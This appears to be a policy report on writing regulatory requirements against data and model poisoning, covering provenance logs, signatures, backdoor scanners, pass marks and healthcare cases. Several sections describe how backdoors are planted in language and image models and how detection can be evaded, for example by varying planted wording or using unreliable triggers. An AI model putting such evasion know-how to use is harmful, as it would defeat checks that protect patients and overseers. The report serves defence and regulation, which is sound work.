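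The list of assets should cover everything an attacker might alter. That includes labels, which are often stored in a separate file from the images they describe, and test data, because someone who corrupts it can hide damage to the training data. The hospital assistant's folder of guidelines belongs on the list too, although the AI Act does not count it as training data.

AESIA also reads the Act's "unauthorised third parties" as including "internal third parties with inadequate functions". Article 15(5) would then cover a dishonest data engineer who corrupts records, whom a narrower reading would leave out. AESIA's guide does not bind courts, but a company in Spain would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

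Once a company knows who has access, a rule can require it to remove unneeded access, give each person a separate account and log every change. The NSA advises that whoever changes the data should sign the change, and that a permanently altered item should be saved as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. For a changed X-ray label, a useful log entry would give the image's number, the old and new labels, the account, the time, the reason and the colleague who approved it. Hospitals often correct diagnoses, so the rule should make corrections visible without making it harder to correct a diagnosis.

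The log also lets a company check each person's work separately. Suppose 50 people each label 2,000 X-rays, and a second reader checks a random 200 from each person. If one labeller falsifies 250 labels, about 25 will be in that person's sample. Honest labellers who mislabel 3% of images will have about six errors in their samples, so the dishonest one stands out. Across all 100,000 images, the false labels would raise the error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. The method fails if an attacker controls many accounts and changes a few labels from each, so the company also has to verify who is behind every account.

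### Hashes, signatures and a fixed copy

A hash is a short code that changes whenever a file does and has the same length however large the file is. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

A hash offers little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and its hash. With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact file. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. The NSA suggests using trusted certificate authorities (organisations that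 confirm who owns a key) and signature methods that should withstand quantum computers.

The developer should hash every image and label separately and sign a list of the hashes, because a single hash for a million images would show that something had changed, but not what. This should be done for each training run, including later runs on user feedback or new patient records. The NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before each run, and stopping to audit the whole database if the check fails.

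The developer also needs to keep the data itself, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. Storing it is often affordable. The largest models in the 2025 pretraining experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is roughly one terabyte of text, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Collections of medical scans can be much larger.

Hashes and signatures have a limit that matters when writing a rule. Suppose a hospital is preparing X-rays for a company that makes software that reads scans, and one X-ray shows a nodule, a small growth that may be cancer.

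| When | What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A radiologist labels the X-ray "nodule" | No check yet |
| Tuesday | A clerk with editing rights changes the label to "clear" | No check yet |
| Wednesday | The hospital hashes every image and label and signs the list | No check yet |
| Thursday | The company downloads the data and checks it | Hashes match, signature valid |
| A year later | An inspector checks the company's stored copy | Hashes match, signature valid |

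Both checks correctly show that the label has not changed since Wednesday, but it was already false then. A signature proves that a record is unchanged since someone signed it, but is no evidence that the record was true. If the clerk had waited until Friday and altered the company's stored copy, the inspector would have found a mismatch at once.

If the radiologist had signed the label on Monday, the clerk could have replaced it only under another name, and the log would show the change. But a signature would not expose a dishonest or mistaken radiologist. To find a false label, somebody has to compare it with evidence from outside the file, such as a second radiologist's opinion or a biopsy result. A rule should therefore require people to sign labels when they create them, and require independent checks on a sample of those labels.

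### What the existing formats record

Companies can draw on existing work when designing these records. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA said in 2023 that a software bill of materials, the list of components in a product, should cover AI models and the data they depend on. Several groups have since worked out what such a list should contain.

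The fullest official list comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries and working with the European Commission. It adds AI-specific items to the ordinary software list, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. For each dataset, the G7 group recommends ten items:

- name
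- description
- content
- identifier
- hash
- provenance
- statistical properties
- sensitivity
- the software and earlier datasets it depends on
- licence

Provenance here means where the data came from and how it was collected, cleaned and labeled. None of this is compulsory, and the group warns that a list offers no protection until it is connected to other tools, such as trackers of known vulnerabilities.

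The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, instead wanted buyers and users of data to know whether a dataset was suitable and legal to use. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight subjects the Alliance's standards cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The standards body OASIS (2025) took over the work, starting from the Alliance's version 1.0.0. OASIS's own version 1.0 is still a draft, dated 7 May 2026, and the comment period ended on 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

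CycloneDX and SPDX are file formats for component lists that software can read. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, written for version 1.7, describes a text-to-speech model and names the earlier model its developer built it from. This is the information that Dempsey and Grotto wanted buyers to have. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the open process that added 36 fields for AI and datasets to SPDX. The paper does not present SPDX as the definitive format and describes CycloneDX as a credible alternative.

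C2PA, a standard for photographs, video and sound, attaches signed information, known as content credentials, to individual files. The credentials record where a file came from and how it was edited.

| Format | Information that helps to trace poisoning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| G7 list | Sources, cleaning and labelling steps, software used, dataset hash | No log of changes to single records |
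| Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS | Source, lineage, issuer, dates, method of generation | No hash among the baseline fields that Bobbit lists |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Earlier models, hashes, people responsible for the data | Describes each dataset as a whole |
| SPDX 3.0 | How people collected and prepared the data, which model trained on it | Describes each dataset as a whole |
| C2PA | Signed origin and edits of each media file | Does not protect labels kept in a separate file |

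Suppose the scan reader's maker learns that one employee of a labelling firm falsified labels in March. A properly completed G7 list would show which datasets the firm worked on but not which images the employee labelled, so the maker would have to discard or recheck everything from the firm. C2PA would not help either, because the credentials attached to an X-ray remain valid if someone changes its label in a spreadsheet. A rule can adopt one of these formats for exchanging information between companies, but it should also require the maker or the labelling firm to log individual changes.

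IBM helped to create the Alliance's standards with 18 other companies, and its staff tried them out. One draft field asked whether a dataset was anonymised. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) explains that nobody can answer that accurately without knowing several legal definitions, so the company suggested asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. Likewise, a requirement against poisoning is easier to inspect if developers must name the people with editing rights than if they can simply tick a box marked "protected against tampering".

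### How well developers document data now

IBM found that public information about a dataset's origin "can be incorrect or missing", so staff have to find the details by hand. It reported that the new standards made its reviews faster, but it gave no figures and had changed other procedures at the same time. IBM also had an interest in the standards' success because it helped create them.

*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular dataset hosting sites, over 70% of entries omitted the licence, and the licence was wrong in more than 50% of cases. The audit concerned copyright rather than security, but records of who labelled or edited the data are probably no better, since a licence is a single fact that a dataset's creator can easily look up.

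Companies that build on someone else's model may have no records of its training data. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into questions a provider could answer. They examined a system that ranks job applicants with another company's general-purpose model, and concluded that the provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove compliance, especially if the model is closed. A duty to document the data would have to apply to whoever holds the information, or the provider will leave answers blank or guess.

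### Screening for suspicious items

AESIA lists several screening methods but gives no figures for how well they work. The simplest is to look for unusual values. This can be measured with a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. If the values follow a bell curve, a filter that flags everything beyond three standard deviations will flag about 0.27% of legitimate values, or 2,700 in a million. AESIA advises against the z-score when the values do not follow a bell curve, and tells providers to investigate an unusual value before deleting it. An odd-looking scan may come from a patient with a rare disease, and a model trained without such scans will be worse at recognising the disease.

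Another method compares each label with the labels of the most similar items. It might catch the falsified X-ray if the image closely resembles others labelled "nodule". Programs that look for wrong labels are useful, but they produce many false alarms. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag possible errors in ten well-known test datasets, then asked people to check the flagged labels. About half were wrong. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3% of the labels in the datasets were wrong, with no attacker involved.

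AESIA also suggests training a model with and without a batch of data, and rejecting the batch if it makes the model less accurate. This would catch crude sabotage but miss a backdoor like the white square in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, which left accuracy almost unchanged.

STRIP is designed to detect backdoors by blending other images into a suspect image and checking whether the model's output changes. The output for an ordinary image changes as the blending obscures it, but a trigger tends to keep the output the same. In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues missed fewer than 1% of the images with triggers, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The method needs a trained model, so a developer who wants to screen training data has to train a trial model first. It would not detect the falsified X-ray, which has no trigger.

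The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested and the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested both did badly at screening text. A developer can use a language model to choose documents for people to review, but should not rely on it to confirm that a dataset is free of poisoned data.

Even a very good filter creates a lot of work when poisoned items are rare. Suppose 250 of a million X-rays have false labels, and a filter catches 90% of them. The table shows how much a radiologist would have to review, at one minute per image.

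| False-alarm rate | False labels flagged | Honest labels flagged | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 225 | About 1,000 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 225 | About 10,000 | 170 hours |
| 5% | 225 | About 50,000 | 840 hours |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one in 220 flagged images has a false label, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, so a rule should require providers to report both.

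Providers can measure these rates by adding known false records to a copy of the dataset and counting how many the filter finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, the true detection rate for that type of error is probably between 83% and 94%. If the law set a pass mark, providers would have an incentive to plant the errors their filter finds most easily, so an inspector should choose the test records. The result would still apply only to attacks like those in the test.

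### Web pages without known authors

Most text on the web has no identifiable author. If a rule required a known author for every item, no high-risk system could use a large language model, because these models are trained on web text. But exempting web data would leave the source most exposed to poisoning unprotected.

A workable compromise would base the record-keeping requirements on the data's purpose. For general pretraining text, the developer would record each page's address, the time of collection and a hash, and keep a copy. For the data that teaches the system its high-risk task, such as labelled X-rays or past triage decisions, the developer would need a full history. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining can survive later training, so the rule would also need requirements for the finished model.

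A limit on how much text a developer may take from any one website would stop an attacker from filling a single site with poisoned pages. It would do little against someone who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites, the method that Graf and colleagues simulated. Developers could strip out comment sections, or record them as a separate source that they can remove later.

### Data that a developer cannot disclose

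Developers may want to keep their datasets secret from competitors, and hospitals cannot publish patient files. A rule against poisoning doesn't require publication. An inspector can examine the data on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality, and buyers can receive a summary.

The developer can also give the regulator its signed list of hashes before training begins. If someone later suspects poisoning, the regulator can ask to see the data and check it against the list. If the developer had removed embarrassing records first, the data would no longer match the list. The list reveals almost nothing about the data except for short entries such as "nodule" or "clear", which anyone can identify by hashing likely words and looking for a match. The developer therefore has to add secret random characters to short entries before hashing them.

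Privacy law may oblige a hospital to delete a patient's records, which conflicts with a requirement to keep everything. The NSA accepts that developers may sometimes have to delete old material from a log that otherwise only grows. A rule could let them delete the content and keep an entry recording when and why they deleted it.

### Datasets older than the rule

The aid system in AESIA's example trains on ten years of past decisions. Some of the officials who made those decisions have probably left, and the old database may not show who changed what. If the rule banned such data, many public bodies would have nothing to train on. But if it exempted old datasets entirely, developers would have a reason to prefer them.

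The developer could instead sign the dataset as it stands, mark the missing parts of its history as unknown, and log every change from then on. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group already recommends entering "unknown" when whoever compiles a component list cannot calculate a model's hash. Signing prevents later tampering, but it preserves any false records already in the dataset, as it did with the X-ray.

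Experts could then check a random sample. If they checked 3,000 records and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the dataset was wrong. A dataset of a million records could still contain almost 1,000 false ones, about four times the number that poisoned models in the pretraining experiments. To lower that limit to 250, they would have to check about 12,000 records and find no errors.

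At the 3% error rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated, a sample of 3,000 labels would contain about 90 honest mistakes, and one or two deliberate ones would look no different. Checking a sample can therefore show that an old dataset is generally accurate, but it cannot rule out poisoning. Where a wrong answer could kill or imprison someone, a regulator could reasonably require developers to relabel undocumented data before they use it.

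## Writing a requirement for the model: suppliers, tampering and tests

Good records of a company's own data won't reveal a backdoor in a model it got from someone else, so a rule also needs requirements for the model itself. prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, is the most developed attempt to write them. CEN-CENELEC's full draft costs at least €149.80, but its contents list, introduction, scope and many of its definitions are free to read.

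### The sequence in the draft standard

CEN-CENELEC arranged the draft as a series of steps, each building on the one before. The table shows how a company might follow them if it built a scan reader on an image model downloaded from the web.

| Step in the draft | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Relevant circumstances | Hospitals run the software on their own servers, and we retrain it every quarter |
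| Vulnerabilities | We don't know what data the downloaded model learned from |
| Threats | Someone may have planted a backdoor before we downloaded it |
| Risks | The software could miss a tumour, which is unlikely but very serious |
| Measures | We check signatures, search for triggers and keep earlier versions |
| Tests | We repeat the trigger search on every new version |
| Documents | We file the results, and our reasons for leaving anything out |

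This order makes the company think about its own system before it buys a security product. But a company that overlooks a vulnerability will probably have no measure or test for it later. A compulsory annex on AI-specific assets (the things an attacker might target) should make such gaps less likely.

For both data poisoning and model poisoning, the draft sorts measures into the five kinds named in the AI Act: prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. CEN-CENELEC defines detection as identifying an attack or attempted attack at any time from training to operation. Control means limiting the consequences over time so the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

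The scan reader's maker might prevent model poisoning by accepting only signed models, and detect it by searching for triggers. If the search raised an alarm, the company could respond by telling hospitals to switch the software off, and resolve the problem by replacing the model. As a control, a radiologist could read every scan the software marks as clear, so that an undetected backdoor would do less harm.

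### How objective the criteria are

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. This is hard to deliver because the draft also lets providers justify alternatives. For example, a small company might decide that it can't afford a trigger search and send its supplier a questionnaire instead. An assessor would then have to judge how convincing the company's reasons were.

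CEN-CENELEC also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft provides no "guarantees against all possible attacks". The clauses on poisoning-resistance testing and on acceptance criteria for all the tests each take up less than a page. That is too short to set a numerical pass mark for every type of model and attack, especially in a standard that isn't specific to any sector. "Objective" probably means an assessor can check whether the company followed the steps and met the targets it set for itself.

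The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but real attacks may involve both. For example, an intruder could use a stolen password to replace a model file. A company that applied only this standard might check its downloaded model carefully but leave the server poorly protected. The draft's annex on organisational controls contains only recommendations, so lawmakers who want two people to approve every change to a model should write that into the rule itself.

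### Signing the model

Google (2025) worked with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer to release a free model-signing tool through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a single document for the maker to sign. A developer can sign a list of hashes for a dataset in much the same way.

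Companies already use the technology that a legal duty to sign models would require. According to OpenSSF, the signing tool works with models of any format and size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

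The rule should specify what the maker must sign. A released model usually comes with settings and templates, which are text files that arrange a user's question before the model receives it. If the maker signs only the parameters, an attacker can change a template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind and gives the remedy, which is to sign the whole release and check it when the model runs. Sites that share open models rarely do this, because they treat templates as code that users are free to edit.

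Suppliers also often compress a model by rounding its parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The compressed file has a different hash, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". A rule could close part of the gap by requiring whoever compresses a model to sign the new version and identify the signed version they started from, as with fine-tuning.

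*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise argues that each company in the chain needs a way to vouch for its own contribution. It adds that checking the model file does not protect the surrounding software, such as training programs or hardware drivers.

When OpenSSF (2025) announced its signing format, it was still planning to add information about data sources, so a buyer had to get evidence about the training data separately.

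### Checking models from suppliers

A downloaded model may contain malware, which runs as soon as someone loads the file, or a backdoor in its parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against malicious code, but a poisoned model contains no such code. A hospital's security staff could scan a backdoored model, find nothing and conclude that it was safe. A rule should therefore list malware scanning and backdoor testing as separate checks.

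AESIA advises providers to verify every element of their supply chain. In one of its examples, a company runs automated security scans on each new release and whenever it adds training data. The company also reviews its security every quarter and pays for an outside audit once a year. A small firm could copy most of this schedule, though the audit would be expensive.

The provider also needs some things only the supplier can give: a signed release, the name of the model the supplier started from, the results of any poisoning tests, and a promise to report problems found later. If the supplier refuses, as the maker of a free model may, the provider should have to run the tests itself or choose another model.

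### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A tester who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for changes that the developer didn't intend. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests this idea on a type of poisoning that has no trigger phrase. The attacker adds a few training examples that make the model insert chosen words whenever it does a particular task. One poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the verses it wrote.

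The test gives both versions prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their next-word predictions differ. It selects the three tasks with the largest differences and collects 90 answers from each version on each task. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the new version's answers and in none of the old version's, the test flags the model.

The researchers fine-tuned 108 poisoned copies of a Llama model and 108 of a Qwen model, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The test flagged the model and identified the right task for 56 of the Llama copies and 61 of the Qwen copies. Many of the attacks it missed had not worked well. The planted words appeared at least 60% of the time in 53 of the Llama copies, and the test found 45 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. During fine-tuning, that model had picked up the habit of writing "make sure".

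The test needs only the models' answers and the probabilities of the five most likely next words. Measurements of internal activity did better only when the tester also had a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which a buyer rarely has. A supplier could therefore allow the test without sharing its model's parameters, but the tester would also need to query the earlier version, so a rule should require suppliers to keep that version available.

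The tester must also put the right tasks on the test's list. When Sun and colleagues took the poisoned task off the list, the test passed 100 of the 108 Llama copies as clean. For a triage system, the list should include the kinds of notes and summaries the hospital will request. An attacker who kept varying the planted wording could also evade the test.

Khilar's method compares models' parameters instead of their answers. At first it flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. After Khilar adjusted the scores for this, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. A pass mark based on one supplier's models may therefore fail clean models from a supplier that trains differently.

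### Searching for triggers

If no earlier version is available, a tester can search for a trigger in the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that uses language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model fills in the rest from memory. It repeats this with 510 different settings and picks out recurring fragments of text. It then adds the most suspicious fragments to simple questions and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

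The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a hateful sentence after a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It didn't always need the exact trigger, because part of the phrase often set off the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed phrases and warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the complete trigger.

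Sun and colleagues ran the published scanner on four models with triggers, and it detected two. Four models are too few to prove that the original figures were too high, but the result is a good reason to have outsiders repeat a supplier's tests. Unsurprisingly, the scanner also missed all 18 models that the team had poisoned without a trigger.

Some triggers are a subject or a tone rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced from memory related to the backdoor, so a scanner looking for repeated fragments would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

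IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, funded TrojAI, a much larger trial of detection tools. Teams submitted programs, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one round on language models in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The four best programs in that round separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need a reliable backdoor.

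Reese and colleagues also found that techniques that worked on images often failed on text, so a hospital can't assume that a tool tested on chatbots will work on its scan reader.

Some false alarms came from clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts too, so a developer should investigate an alarm even when it is confident that nobody has tampered with the model.

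### Training on deliberately corrupted copies

Trigger searches and comparisons look for an attack that has already happened. A developer can also corrupt copies of its own training data and measure how much poisoned data the model tolerates, which shows how easily an attack would succeed.

The developer first trains one copy of the model on clean data for comparison. It then trains other copies on data containing, for instance, 10, 30 and 100 false records, and measures how often the planted behaviour appears and whether ordinary accuracy falls. It should repeat each run with different false records, because results vary, and keep the corrupted copies on a separate machine so that nobody releases one by accident.

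The success of a poisoning attack depends heavily on the task. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, only 3 of 36 attacks on long narratives succeeded, because the planted words made up a small part of each long example. When the researchers shortened the examples but kept the planted words, the attacks worked better. A developer that tested only long documents could badly overestimate how much poisoning its model can withstand.

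The number of false records an attack needs is hard to interpret unless the developer compares it with the number that one person could insert. If 30 false labels are enough to plant a backdoor in a scan reader, and a dishonest labeller could add 200 before anyone noticed, the company should fail this test, however accurate its software is. It could pass by checking more of each person's work or by having two people label every image. The regulator's pass mark would then depend on the company's own controls, which an inspector can verify.

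The test is affordable for fine-tuning, where the datasets are fairly small, but few companies could afford to pretrain a large language model several times. The test also covers only the attacks the developer thought of trying.

### Setting a pass mark

A duty to test is weak if it doesn't specify a required result. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks. The only check it lists for resistance to attacks is whether anyone has carried out red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. An assessor could complete this check without asking what the testers found.

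Before setting a pass mark for models, a regulator needs to know how well the testing tools work. The table compares results from 2026, including those from *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-on files that change what an image generator draws.

| Test | Poisoned models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (Sun and colleagues) | 117 of 216 | 1 of 30 |
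| Trigger search (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| The same search, repeated by Sun and colleagues | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Scan of image add-ons (*TokenScanner*) | 96.55% | 10.95% |

The teams tested different attacks, so the table isn't a ranking. The samples are also small. Even with no false alarms among 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

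Most tools can be made stricter so that they find more poisoned models, but they then also flag more clean ones. Sun and colleagues showed this by varying how many tasks their test examined closely in each model.

| Tasks examined | Poisoned Llama models found (of 108) | Clean models flagged (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 0 |
| 5 | 61 | 2 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 |

When the test examined ten tasks instead of three, it found eight more poisoned models but also flagged three of the eight clean ones. A regulator might accept that many false alarms for systems that could get someone killed or imprisoned, as long as a flag leads to an investigation rather than an automatic ban.

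The regulator could keep a secret collection of clean and poisoned models for each type of system, as TrojAI's evaluators did. It might approve only detection tools that find at least 80% of the poisoned models and wrongly flag fewer than 5% of the clean ones. To be 95% confident that a tool's false alarm rate is below 5%, the regulator would have to try it on 59 clean models with no false alarms. It would also have to replace the models regularly, because Reese and colleagues found that detection programs easily became too closely fitted to a particular collection. A provider would then run an approved tool on its own model, and would pass if it could explain or fix everything the tool flagged.

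Since theory shows that some planted flaws escape any feasible test, a certificate should never declare a model free of backdoors. It should identify the model by its hash and list the date, the tests used, their measured error rates and the types of attack they cover. It should also expire when anyone retrains or compresses the model.

Even a certificate issued honestly provides limited reassurance. If 1% of the models on the market were poisoned and the test caught half of them, about 0.5% of the certified models would still be poisoned. Nobody knows what percentage of models are actually poisoned, so a regulator can't calculate how safe a certified model is.

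### Recovering after an attack

When a provider discovers a backdoor, the fastest way to get a safe model is usually to roll back to an earlier version. Suppose the company that makes the scan reader updates it every quarter and learns in November that a labeller began falsifying records in May. The July and October versions were trained on the falsified records, but the April version predates them. If the company kept a signed copy of the April version, and the software needed to run it, it may be able to restore that version the same day.

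If the company rolls back to the April version, it has to test that version again before hospitals rely on it, because it may be less accurate or lack later corrections. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, every version will contain it and the company must start again with a different model. In the meantime, radiologists would have to read the scans without the software.

Retraining takes longer and can fail if some poisoned records remain. *Potion* describes tests in which the model's owner had found only some of the poisoned examples. Removing those and retraining from scratch undid 40.68% of the poisoning, compared with 93.72% for a method that adjusted the existing model. The company would therefore be wise to discard everything the labeller handled from May onwards.

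Repairing the model without retraining may not be enough, because Reese and colleagues regard complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. *MUBox* counts a repair as successful only if the attack works far less often and the model stays accurate on clean data. A rule could require a repaired model to meet at least this standard before it returns to use. Where a mistake could kill someone, a regulator could require the model to be replaced with a clean version if one exists.

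A written recovery plan may be useless when the provider needs it. The stored model may require software that nobody has any more, or the only engineer who knows how to install it may have left. Providers should have to practise a rollback once a year and record how long it took.

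## Applying the requirements in healthcare

Hospitals find it hard to control training data because radiology technicians, laboratory staff, clerks and research coordinators all need to write to records that a model may later learn from. Patient privacy also limits who may compare the records afterwards. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that poisoning can affect medical AI, but neither American nor European regulators yet prescribe a particular test for it.

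### What researchers have measured and what they have estimated

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al., 2026) combines the results of 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios. These include a poisoned scan reader, a biased system for allocating donor organs, and a backdoor in a pre-trained model that many hospitals buy. Abtahi said the aim was to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur, in an interview published by his university, Karolinska Institutet in Sweden (*AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*, 2026).

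The paper's main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, with attacks typically succeeding at least 60% of the time | Other researchers' laboratory experiments |
| Hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice, and sometimes years | The team's judgment |
| One poisoned pre-trained model could affect 50 to 200 institutions | The team's projection |
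| Comparing several models' answers would expose an attack | A proposal the team marks "unvalidated" |

Even the laboratory results are weak evidence about hospitals. The experiments listed under medical imaging mostly used everyday photographs and only some medical images. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed barely depends on the size of the dataset, but they tested this only on models that generate text. The paper applies their finding to scan readers as well. A company that makes a scan reader should therefore measure how much poisoning its own model tolerates instead of relying on the figure of 100 to 500.

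Abtahi and colleagues rated their confidence in each scenario, giving five a "medium" and three a "low". No scenario received a "high", which they reserved for those with direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

The estimated delays are even less certain. The paper gives the usual delay as 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months later in the text, and 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusion. Estimates for individual scenarios range from three months for a scheduling system to five years for organ allocation, where there are few patients and transplant results take years to appear. No attack on a hospital model has been documented, so these figures cannot be checked against a real case.

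An attack could plausibly go undetected for a long time, though. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until 2022. That adjustment was public, and a hidden one would be harder to find. If an attack took a year to discover, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the AI Act, would have none from when the attack began. A rule for healthcare should require hospitals to keep logs for several years.

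### Medical misinformation in a chatbot's training text

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team is based, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

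The false text made up 0.001% of the training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The prompts were meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary patient questions might produce fewer.

The team also built a screen that checks a chatbot's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about 80% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, it would miss 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers and raise more than 200 false alarms. Harmful answers are probably much rarer in a working hospital than in the simulation, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

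The screen is still useful because it works on any language model and runs on ordinary computers. It doesn't depend on finding the poisoned documents, so it could also catch a false claim the chatbot took from an altered guideline. But it can be no more reliable than its database. A hospital that uses the screen should control who can edit the database, just as it does with its training data.

### Comparing models and limiting their answers

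Abtahi and colleagues propose another check, called MEDLEY, which runs several different models on the same case and sends disagreements to a doctor. A hospital could run its scan reader alongside a competitor's product and the previous version, using the signed copy that the provider keeps for a rollback. If only the newest version began to miss pneumonia in one group of patients, staff would investigate.

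Even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed as often, a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would have 3,000 to 5,000 disagreements without any attack. MEDLEY would therefore look for changes in the usual pattern of disagreement instead of treating each one as suspicious. The MEDLEY team has not measured how many false alarms this would cause or how much computing it would need. MEDLEY would also fail if all its models came from the same poisoned pre-trained model, so a regulator should not make it compulsory yet.

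Developers can also restrict the outputs a model can produce. Dynasmile, a program for orthodontists, turns video of a smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements. Simple software can then reject anatomically impossible results. Such checks are inexpensive and easy to inspect, but they would miss wrong measurements that are still plausible, and a careful attacker would choose those.

### Does privacy law protect attackers?

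Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can help an attacker stay hidden. In one of their scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to book real appointments and describe invented symptoms. AI software that takes notes for doctors adds these false accounts to the hospital's records, and the hospital later trains other models on them. A provenance record would show nothing wrong, because the appointments really took place and authorised staff handled the notes. Someone would have to compare many patients' records to notice that strangers were telling similar stories.

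The paper calls this a legal paradox, because the hospital needs evidence to justify the comparison but can get that evidence only by making the comparison. But it also accepts that HIPAA, the American law on health records, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allow hospitals to use data for purposes such as healthcare operations and security. It concludes that the difficulties are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The exceptions in the two laws support that milder conclusion, though they help more in some situations than others.

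Within a single American hospital, privacy law conflicts little with searching for poisoned data. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records without consent for its own operations, including quality checks and fraud detection. Its Security Rule also covers improper alteration of those records. According to Abtahi and colleagues, most institutions nevertheless avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. Official guidance confirming that hospitals can search for poisoning might therefore achieve more than a change in the law.

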